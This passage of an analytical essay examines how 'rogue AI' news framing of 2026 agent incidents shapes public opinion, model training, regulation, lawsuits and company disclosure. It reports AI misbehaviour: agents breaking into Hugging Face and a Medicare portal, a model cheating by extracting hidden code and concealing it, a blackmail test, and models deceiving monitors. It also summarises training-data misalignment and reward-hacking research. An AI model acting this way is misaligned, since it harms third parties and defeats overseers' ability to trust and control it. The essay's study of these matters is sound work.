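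The researchers began with features such as whether AI was the grammatical doer, whether its verb described a human action, and whether the headline mentioned the future or raised a fear such as an uprising. They kept nine features, statistically reduced them to three components, and added these into one score from 0 to 10. The average score was 10.59 per cent higher in the six months after ChatGPT's launch than in the six months before. It rose by 61.41 per cent in regional papers and fell by 6.82 per cent in national papers.

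The nine features are not especially consistent with one another. Their reliability score, McDonald's omega, was 0.587, and researchers usually look for about 0.7. The index's name can also mislead, because the researchers scored headlines and did not survey readers. If anxious headlines make people anxious, readers of the regional papers should have become more worried than readers of the national ones. A survey comparing the two groups would have been a good test.

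Polls taken over time give little sign that the 2026 stories had a large effect on public opinion. In March, Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September, after the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, the figure in the Quinnipiac University Poll was 53 per cent. However, a question about daily life may be a poor way to detect fear of rogue agents, since few people run systems like the ones that were broken into.

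Public opinion of AI had also been getting worse before the September disclosures. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. The Hugging Face story may have contributed, but so may worries about jobs or people's own experience with chatbots. In September the heads of AI companies were publicly asking for a slowdown, which could have alarmed people who had not read about any incident. Editors may also choose frightening stories because their readers are already frightened.

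People may see a mind in a machine without much prompting from news coverage. Freire and colleagues describe a theory from the study of religion that humans evolved to detect agents too readily, because mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. They also cite a classic experiment in which people watched simple shapes move on a screen and saw a story of pursuit and fear. A reader with this tendency could find a motive even in a plain headline like "agent accessed hospital records".

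Experiments are better at showing causes. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a video under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. Everyone then rated the extent to which language models have 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. People who watched the companion video attributed more of these capacities to the models than the other groups did. The result held in a second study of 604 people nine months later.

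The machine and tool videos changed how much people trusted language models and how they felt about them, but not their beliefs about the models' mental capacities. This suggests it may be easier to persuade people that a model has a mind than to talk them out of that belief. The machine video did make viewers in the second study less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

People who believe software can have intentions can more easily believe it had bad ones, so the companion result bears on "rogue" stories. But the video openly argued that language models could be social partners, which few news reports do, and a companion is a friendly figure. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording of neutral articles and found almost no effect, though readers of their articles about dangers became more pessimistic. News coverage can probably change how worried people are, but nobody has shown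 that it gives them a particular theory of why AI systems misbehave.

### Stories about AI as training data

Some researchers worry that language models also learn from this coverage, since much of their training text comes from the web. If most of the AI systems in that text lie, scheme and escape, a model told to act as an AI assistant may predict that assistants do those things, and act accordingly. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. On this theory, a thousand stories about a rogue hospital agent breaking in could make later agents slightly more likely to do the same.

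In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with unflattering mentions of other intelligent non-human characters. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They had written the invented documents to match only the scenarios drawn from articles, so that they could use the scenarios drawn from textbooks to see whether any effect would spread.

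| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of filtering is the best evidence for the theory, because it involves text that people wrote. But the filter removed science fiction, safety research and technology marketing along with the news, so the result cannot show how much journalism contributed. The invented documents also mixed news articles with research papers, lectures and film plots.

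The 51 per cent figure is much less alarming than it looks, because a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The extra documents may only have removed a slight preference for behaving well. They had no effect on the textbook scenarios, even though Tice and colleagues had supplied an average of 2,780 documents about misbehaviour for every article scenario. Real news stories would rarely match a model's later situation as closely as those documents matched the article scenarios.

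Before releasing their models, commercial developers also train them further to be helpful and safe. After a basic version of this training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out. They did find a lasting increase in misalignment with some other methods of adding these documents late in training. The benefit of the documents about well-behaved AI was more robust. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions in 9 per cent of the article scenarios, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

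All four models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied by chance. The models also only chose between two written options. A model that selects "ask the hospital for permission" in a quiz might still break in after trying and failing for an hour to get the data.

Other research suggests that the problem extends beyond stories about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training an assistant on 6,000 stories about human characters could make it behave in misaligned ways in response to a particular cue. In another experiment, the assistant adopted characters' preferences, even when the stories conveyed a dislike only through body language. If stories about humans can have this effect, removing every article about rogue AI would not solve the problem. But the researchers trained their models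 on a concentrated set of stories, whereas a news report is a tiny part of the text in a model's usual training data.

In an Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat for rewards could start misbehaving in other ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that the misbehavior no longer spread when they trained the model on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. A possible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating takes on the other traits it associates with cheats. News stories that describe every break-in as the work of a villain might strengthen that association, though nobody appears to have tested this with real news.

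Even if such stories do some harm, developers choose what their models learn from, and a company that blamed newspapers for its agent's break-in would be leaving out that choice. The company could keep the bad news in its training data and add helpful documents like those Tice and colleagues used. In many of those documents, an AI system considers a harmful action and decides against it, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face incident. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit and lowered scores on tests of general ability by about two percentage points.

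## How blame in the news reaches regulators, lawmakers and courts

Unlike most newspaper readers, regulators, lawmakers and judges can make AI companies change what they do. News coverage may influence these officials in two steps. It first puts an incident on their agenda, since agencies can't investigate everything and politicians need something to say when reporters ask about it. Its account of the cause then makes some remedies seem more sensible than others. Entman thought recommending a remedy was one of four things a frame could do.

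The hospital agent illustrates the second step. Officials who think the agent turned malicious will want stricter tests, stronger containment or slower development of such systems. If they think a criminal tricked it, they will want to catch the criminal and make misuse harder. If they think the developer left out a safeguard, they may fine the developer or make it easier for the hospital to sue.

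Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act, a containment remedy, argued for it in the language of "rogue" stories. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation. Lieu's office said in a press release, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that hacks by rogue agents made the bill more urgent.

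Even here, the remedy only loosely matches the account of who was at fault. The bill's supporters blamed rogue models, but since Congress can't fine a model, companies would have to maintain the off switch and pay the penalties.

News coverage can enter official files through citations. In July the Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), commented on an AI policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and a footnote cited Conger's New York Times report, which has "Went Rogue" in its title. The footnote shows that the headline reached the FTC, but not that it changed anyone's mind there. Lawyers also picked up the word "rogue". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) called their alert to clients *AI Gone Rogue*, and another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), explained that a rogue agent "does not necessarily act with malicious intent".

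### The FTC chairman and his agency's investigation

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, two days after Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare break-in. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that Ferguson criticised human-like language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" He wanted the FTC to enforce existing law before Congress considered new powers.

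Ferguson's comparison works best when the tool does what it was told. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, and the agents that entered the Medicare portal were supposed to be collecting data. OpenAI could still be responsible for those break-ins on different grounds, just as the owner of a boiler that explodes may owe the neighbours damages even though nobody intended the explosion. Experiments have so far found no good evidence that human-like language has a shielding effect among readers. The word "rogue" also seems to have come from newsrooms, not from OpenAI.

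Zweifel-Keegan treats the speech as part of a shift in the Trump administration's message. In 2024 Ferguson, not yet chair, opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer because other people might use its tool to deceive. As recently as April 2026, he told lawmakers that the FTC shouldn't be an overarching regulator of AI, as Koenig reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (2026).

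Ferguson may have changed his mind less than this suggests. Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, while OpenAI was running its own agents. In both cases he held the user of the tool responsible. If that is his principle, he might be more sympathetic to a developer when a customer's agent does the damage, as in the PocketOS deletion.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Ferguson's speech can't have prompted the investigation, which had already begun. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a New York Post report that it had been under way for months. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) says it started earlier in the year. CBS News dated it to the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic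 Over Consumer Risks* (2026). These dates are too vague to show whether the investigation began before the Hugging Face disclosure on 21 July.

Reports also differ on the role of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the break-in. Capelouto and Gold's headline lists it alongside the two companies as a subject of the investigation. CBS reported that the FTC planned to request information from it, which an agency might do with any witness.

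On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that agencies use to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi broke the story in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says that, according to Curi's source, each demand was more than 50 pages long and the FTC planned to make top executives testify. The FTC asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies, and marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. If a company promised that its agents were under control when it knew they weren't, the FTC could act on that deception without having to determine the agents' intent.

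The demands are not a finding of wrongdoing, and some critics doubt that the FTC will go much further. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, advised taking the investigation with "a huge grain of salt" because Ferguson had said that President Trump decides what the agency does. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she also complained that chief executives who had been "on notice" of the danger were proclaiming that agents were "going rogue". Her criticism of the companies is close to Ferguson's, though they belong to opposing political camps.

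### The Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI"

On the day the FTC confirmed its investigation, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, 2026). In this title, AI agents are the attackers, the United States is the victim, and no company appears.

Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican in charge, nevertheless blamed companies. He had opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). At the hearing he described agents as products and summed up his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to testify.

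The day before the hearing, Hawley announced a bill that would combine remedies from two of the three accounts. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. A separate bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control.

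Other senators drew different conclusions. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews. They all attended the same hearing, so party seems to predict their positions much better than the word "rogue" does. The White House chose a milder remedy that week, safety commitments by AI companies that Trump called "morally binding".

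### Why hacking law fits agents badly

At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking any of the long reports on OpenAI's summer and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment", complete with the defendant's own confession. Lieu's office had already argued in *AI models are escaping their cages* that a human who did the same thing would have committed a felony.

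Ohm's substitution adds an element missing from the original reports, since an employee who broke into Hugging Face would normally know that the access was unauthorised. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies to people who access a computer intentionally. Justice Department guidance requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, points out that nobody at the AI companies told the agents to attack outside victims. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under current law.

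Charging the company instead of an individual doesn't solve the problem. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. ("Scienter" is the legal term for a guilty state of mind.) If no employee intended the break-in and the law doesn't recognise an agent's intentions, a prosecutor has no intent to prove. Verbs such as "decided" and "schemed" don't help, because they attribute intent to the agent rather than to an employee.

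Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thinks companies are losing this defence. Kajunju told Johnson that the first company whose agents broke out could say it didn't know this was possible, but that nobody can say so after the third or fourth case. The Star's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, similarly reports that experts would clearly hold a company responsible if its executives understood the predicted risks.

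This argument suits civil law better than criminal law. A company that knows agents sometimes break into computers, and runs another test without better barriers, may well be negligent, and negligence can be enough in a civil case. But knowing of the risk is not the same as intending an agent to break into a particular computer.

Ohm's substitution could also become the legal rule, so that a court would ask whether a human who did what the agent did would have broken the law. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "fictive approach" and objects that agents can do things that would be very hard for a person. Jurors might struggle to imagine the human equivalent of hundreds of copies of one model leaving notes for each other. The essay argues instead for giving agents legal duties of their own. Congress could still make the company liable for an agent's breach, much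 as employers are often liable for what their employees do.

Ohm considered negligence, product liability and consumer protection law more promising, though he expected a lot of confusing case law. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove carelessness. Liu reports that Ohm proposed it for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and a website for sharing AI models is arguably not critical infrastructure.

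A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. It asked for an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but not for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### "The AI did it" as a defence

In the best-known case about blaming a chatbot, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. It told him that he could claim the reduction after his flight. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

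In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. Air Canada had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

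The tribunal interpreted Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but some news stories presented this as the airline's own claim. The ruling is also weaker authority than its fame suggests, because a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot was speaking to a customer on the company's behalf. Nobody doubted whose chatbot it was or that Moffatt was entitled to rely on it, so the case raised easier questions than one in which an agent breaks into a stranger's computer during a test.

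Under California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, Rutherford (2026) told organisations that run agents that the question was no longer whether AI can go rogue but "who pays when it does".

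AB 316 settles only part of that question. If a hospital in California sued over the agent that copied its waiting times, neither the charity nor the developer could use the defense that the agent acted on its own. But the hospital would still have to show that one of them was careless. The defendants could argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, that it caused no loss, or that somebody else was at fault. The statute would also allow OpenAI to plead misuse, as it did in the Raine case.

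Congress could go further and make developers liable for any harm their models do to third parties, even if nobody intended it or was careless. That would extend Ohm's proposal to less serious harms. Lack of intent, which protects the company under hacking law, would not be a defense. The rule would fit the Hugging Face break-in well, because nobody at OpenAI meant it to happen and Hugging Face had no part in the test. In the hospital case, the claim would be against the developer, even if the charity had given careless instructions.

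Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). In Europe, the agent incidents revived calls for a liability law after the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that the debate includes harm during testing, before a system goes on sale. Rules written for products on the market may not cover a model that escapes from a laboratory.

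### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint, in which he says that public reporting and OpenAI's own statements had evoked "science fiction fantasies of ‘rogue’ AI systems run amok". Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

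In a passage that Boone quotes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta uses human-like language, saying the models "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. But the subject of the sentence is OpenAI, which "developed, trained and evaluated" them. The worse the models' behaviour sounds, the more careless OpenAI seems for running them, so human-like language works against the company here, as it did in the lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide.

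According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also accuses OpenAI of holding back information, alleging that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and mentioned the technical reports that OpenAI had published. Other labs' failures may show that the problem is hard, but they also make it less plausible that OpenAI could not have foreseen it.

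Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also asking for $2,500 for each violation of California's Unfair Competition Law by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, but it could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Court-ordered changes to how OpenAI tests its models may matter more to the company than the fine.

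Some reporters used the word "rogue" anyway. CalMatters put it in quotation marks in the headline *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) opened with models "going rogue" and acting without proper safeguards. The word had become the name of the topic, even in coverage of someone who rejected it. Bolt had already used it in the headline *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), for an article on Ferguson's speech against such language.

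### Whether the framing or the event moved policy

The events of autumn 2026 don't show that news framing changed policy. Ferguson, Hawley and Bonta all concluded that companies should be held responsible while "rogue" headlines were at their most sensational, and Hawley used "rogue" in the title of his hearing. If the headlines had steered officials towards containment and away from company liability, we would expect these three to have been less interested in liability.

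Officials also had reasons to act other than news coverage. A break-in at a government health portal would alarm a legislator no matter how a newspaper described it. By the time of the hearing, senators could read OpenAI's own long account of the Hugging Face incident and question METR's president, Chris Painter, about it. Both sources gave them much more detail about the cause than headlines did. Bonta's office also served OpenAI with a subpoena on the day of the hearing.

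The coverage may still have mattered for the first step, by making the incidents too prominent to ignore. There is evidence of this effect in other subjects. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters around the world. The US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games or other big news that crowded it off television. Since the Olympics don't change how severe a disaster is, this is good evidence that news attention affected the decision. An equivalent study of AI would compare similar incidents disclosed on quiet and busy news days, but there have probably been too few serious incidents so far.

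Such a study would test attention, not framing. To show that framing changed policy, a researcher would need officials who learned the same facts at about the same time but in different words. An experiment could give two groups of legislative aides the same one-page briefing on the hospital agent, changing only the summary line. One group would read that an AI agent went rogue, and the other that a developer's agent broke in. A third group would read about no incident. All three would then divide a budget between testing, policing misuse and enforcement against companies. Comparing the third group with the other two would show how much of any change came from the event itself.

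Aides in an experiment have no voters or donors to think about, so a study of real decisions would be a useful check. Local editors write their own headlines for the same news agency article, which would give researchers some of the variation they need. They could test whether members of Congress whose local papers chose "rogue" later sponsored more containment bills than members of the same party whose papers chose plainer words. They would also have to measure each member's position before July, because existing fear of AI in a district could explain both the headline and the bill.

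## What AI companies gain and lose from each kind of story

A story about a company's AI can lead to fines and lawsuits, and it can also damage the company's standing with customers, investors and staff. The company can influence the story because it holds the records and usually writes the first account. Its interest is sometimes clear. Amazon protected Kiro, a tool it sells, when it blamed its outage on "user error", and any company would prefer to keep an ignored warning out of the news. It is less clear whether companies gain or lose from "rogue" stories. Some critics think companies welcome them, either because they shift blame to the software or because dangerous software looks powerful. Others worry that such stories hurt the companies that admit to failures, which would make little sense if companies benefited from them.

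### Whether blaming the software protects the company

Besides the word "rogue", Higgins objects to the wording of OpenAI's 25 September announcement that AI agents in its research environment had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". In 53 cases the data included images that people had uploaded. Higgins thinks the wording puts the responsibility on the agents. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) similarly accuses the industry of tending to "blame its models for operating within parameters set by staff".

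Both critics assume that blaming the software reduces the blame on the company. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) tested something close to this by asking how people judge a brand after a mistake by a program or an employee. In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an investment company. Those who weren't told of a mistake rated the company about equally well whether it relied on algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31), where higher is better. Among those told that a mistake had lost customers money, the rating was 4.55 if a program had made it and 3.63 if a manager had.

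The difference also appeared when participants had money at stake. In another study, 157 people read that an electronics retailer had run a Covid fund-raising campaign with the words "Destroy the Chinese Virus". They could then give part of their $1.50 fee to the World Health Organization through that retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if they had read that algorithms designed the advertisement, and 8 cents if they had read that managers did.

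Srinivasan and Abi suggest that people see less of a mind in a program than in an employee, so they hold the program less responsible and think less badly of the brand. A study about a car recall supported this, although this chain accounted for only 0.13 of the 0.42-point difference in ratings. They then tested programs that might seem to have more of a mind, including an investment program named Charles and a machine-learning program that chose which tweets Twitter users saw.

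| What went wrong | Ordinary program | Named or learning program | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in Fiat Chrysler cars | 4.59 | – | 4.17 |
| Investment losses (Charles) | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive tweets (machine learning) | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |

When the program had a human name or could learn, its mistake reduced goodwill toward the brand about as much as an employee's would have. Participants in the Charles study could donate up to $5 of a possible bonus through the investment company. They offered $2.05 after the nameless program's mistake, $1.60 after Charles's and $1.57 after a manager's.

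This is nearly the opposite of the deflection argument. The brand did best when the failure came from plain software that nobody would think to blame, and making the software more humanlike removed the advantage. AI companies may therefore have little of this protection. Srinivasan and Abi also found that people more harshly judged programs that interact with customers or make subjective assessments. Claude, a chatbot with a human name that learned from data, does both.

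The effects are small, though. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the Dr. A.I. experiment, the Charles study needed about 200 people per group to detect an effect of this size reliably, and it had about 124. Its participants also rated Charles barely more human than the nameless program (4.26 against 4.15 out of 7), so it isn't clear that the name worked by making the program seem more human. In the Covid study, participants who read about algorithms forgave the brand a little, but they still mostly thought that a human at the retailer had caused the error (5.81 out of 7).

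Critics of "rogue" wording want to know what happens when a story omits a company's own decisions, such as OpenAI's choice to reduce its safeguards. These stories also don't quite address that question, because they attributed a mistake to either a program or an employee and described no such decision. Joo's experiments come closer. Participants blamed a humanised AI more without blaming the company less, at least when they could blame everyone as much as they liked.

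In *Sorry, Siri*, from the McCombs School of Business, Srinivasan advises companies that giving a program a name and a personality, as with Siri or Tay, is risky if something goes wrong. She also suggests that they advertise technological supervision of their algorithms but perhaps keep quiet about human supervision. Keeping quiet may be good marketing, but it would hide the people a reporter most needs to ask about. If her results carry over to AI agents, a dull phrase like "a software error" would protect a company best. Amazon instead blamed its engineers, perhaps because it cared more about Kiro's reputation than its own.

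### Whether alarming stories are good publicity

A system that escapes a test and hacks a stranger's server must be good at hacking, and a company may not mind if customers and investors notice. The suspicion that AI companies use warnings of danger as hype is older than the "rogue" stories. Fortune (2024) reported that when Miles Brundage left OpenAI that year, he hoped to be more persuasive about AI's dangers from outside, because such warnings are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry".

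Misbehaviour can make a model look more capable. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither number, and judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

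However, the publicity argument doesn't explain companies' motives well in the summer of 2026. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki until outsiders reported it, and was slow to warn Australia about the Medicare break-in. Companies looking for attention don't usually behave like this. The argument fits the Claude blackmail test better, since Anthropic chose to publish the result when it launched a product, although it did so in a system card, where safety tests normally appear.

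Some of the attention was unwelcome. Within four months of admitting to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI faced an FTC investigation, a Senate inquiry, and lawsuits from eight states and then California. Even Higgins, who thinks "rogue" wording lets companies avoid blame, saw a "perfect opportunity" for regulation, though he didn't expect any to pass in 2026.

Frightening stories may still have impressed some customers, and the same story could bring a company both sales and a subpoena. To test whether these stories increase sales, a researcher would need sales figures from before and after a disclosure, and would have to separate the story's effect from that of new models and price changes. Without such figures, the claim that alarming stories sell AI is an inference from how the stories sound. The investigations and lawsuits are documented, so I'd treat publicity as a possible side benefit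 and not as the reason these stories appear.

### Whether bad headlines discourage candour

Anthropic designed and ran the blackmail test and published the result, which led to headlines about a blackmailing AI. A rival that never ran such a test avoided those headlines, so a manager comparing the two companies might well decide that it is safer not to run these tests, or not to publish the results.

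Several former employees have described pressure on what OpenAI publishes. One told Fortune in August 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of highly capable AI, and that "the communications and lobbying wings" had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Two months later Brundage wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that the company had also become "more guarded" about negative economic findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. According to Windows Central, Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left the company, told colleagues that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected the criticism in an internal memo.

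A more serious dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) linked them to the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reported that the three had published a letter saying their dismissal might have a "chilling" effect on other employees. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues may become more cautious about what they write down or pass on.

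This is evidence of pressure inside one company, but the link to news coverage is an inference. The remark about communications staff comes closest to showing that link, since headlines are part of their job. A better test would check whether each company's system cards described fewer failures, or described them in less detail, after a burst of bad coverage.

The blackmail headlines did not stop Anthropic from publishing similar experiments on 16 models a month later. Candour can also earn a company some credit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency. Far fewer people read such an index than read a headline about blackmail, but its readers probably include some of the researchers and officials whose opinion Anthropic cares about.

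Lawsuits may discourage candour more than headlines do. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October cited its own admissions, which gives company lawyers a reason to advise against making them. But California's suit also accuses OpenAI of withholding information about incidents, so keeping quiet is legally risky too.

A company's candid report of its model's misbehaviour can also be reassuring. When METR tested Sol, it was reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and concealment and had shared incidents from internal use. METR wrote that it would worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Its reassurance was partly premature, since OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the models' reasoning during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Still, a company with no embarrassing incidents to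 report may simply not be looking for them, though it may also have a well-behaved model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Reporters would depend less on a company's candour if outsiders could read its records. An evaluator with the logs of a break-in could tell reporters what task the agents had, which safeguards staff had switched off and whether anyone had noticed earlier warnings. Outside testers have usually seen only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

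An evaluator's contract determines how much of its account reaches the public. When METR tested Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the review would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

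Anthropic offered better terms in the autumn. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's reason is that some material could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

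METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the value and limits of this access, although it was about the speed of Anthropic's research rather than a failure. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

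The access did expose a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, Anthropic was less certain and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A reporter who had only the public version could not have known that this estimate was so close to two.

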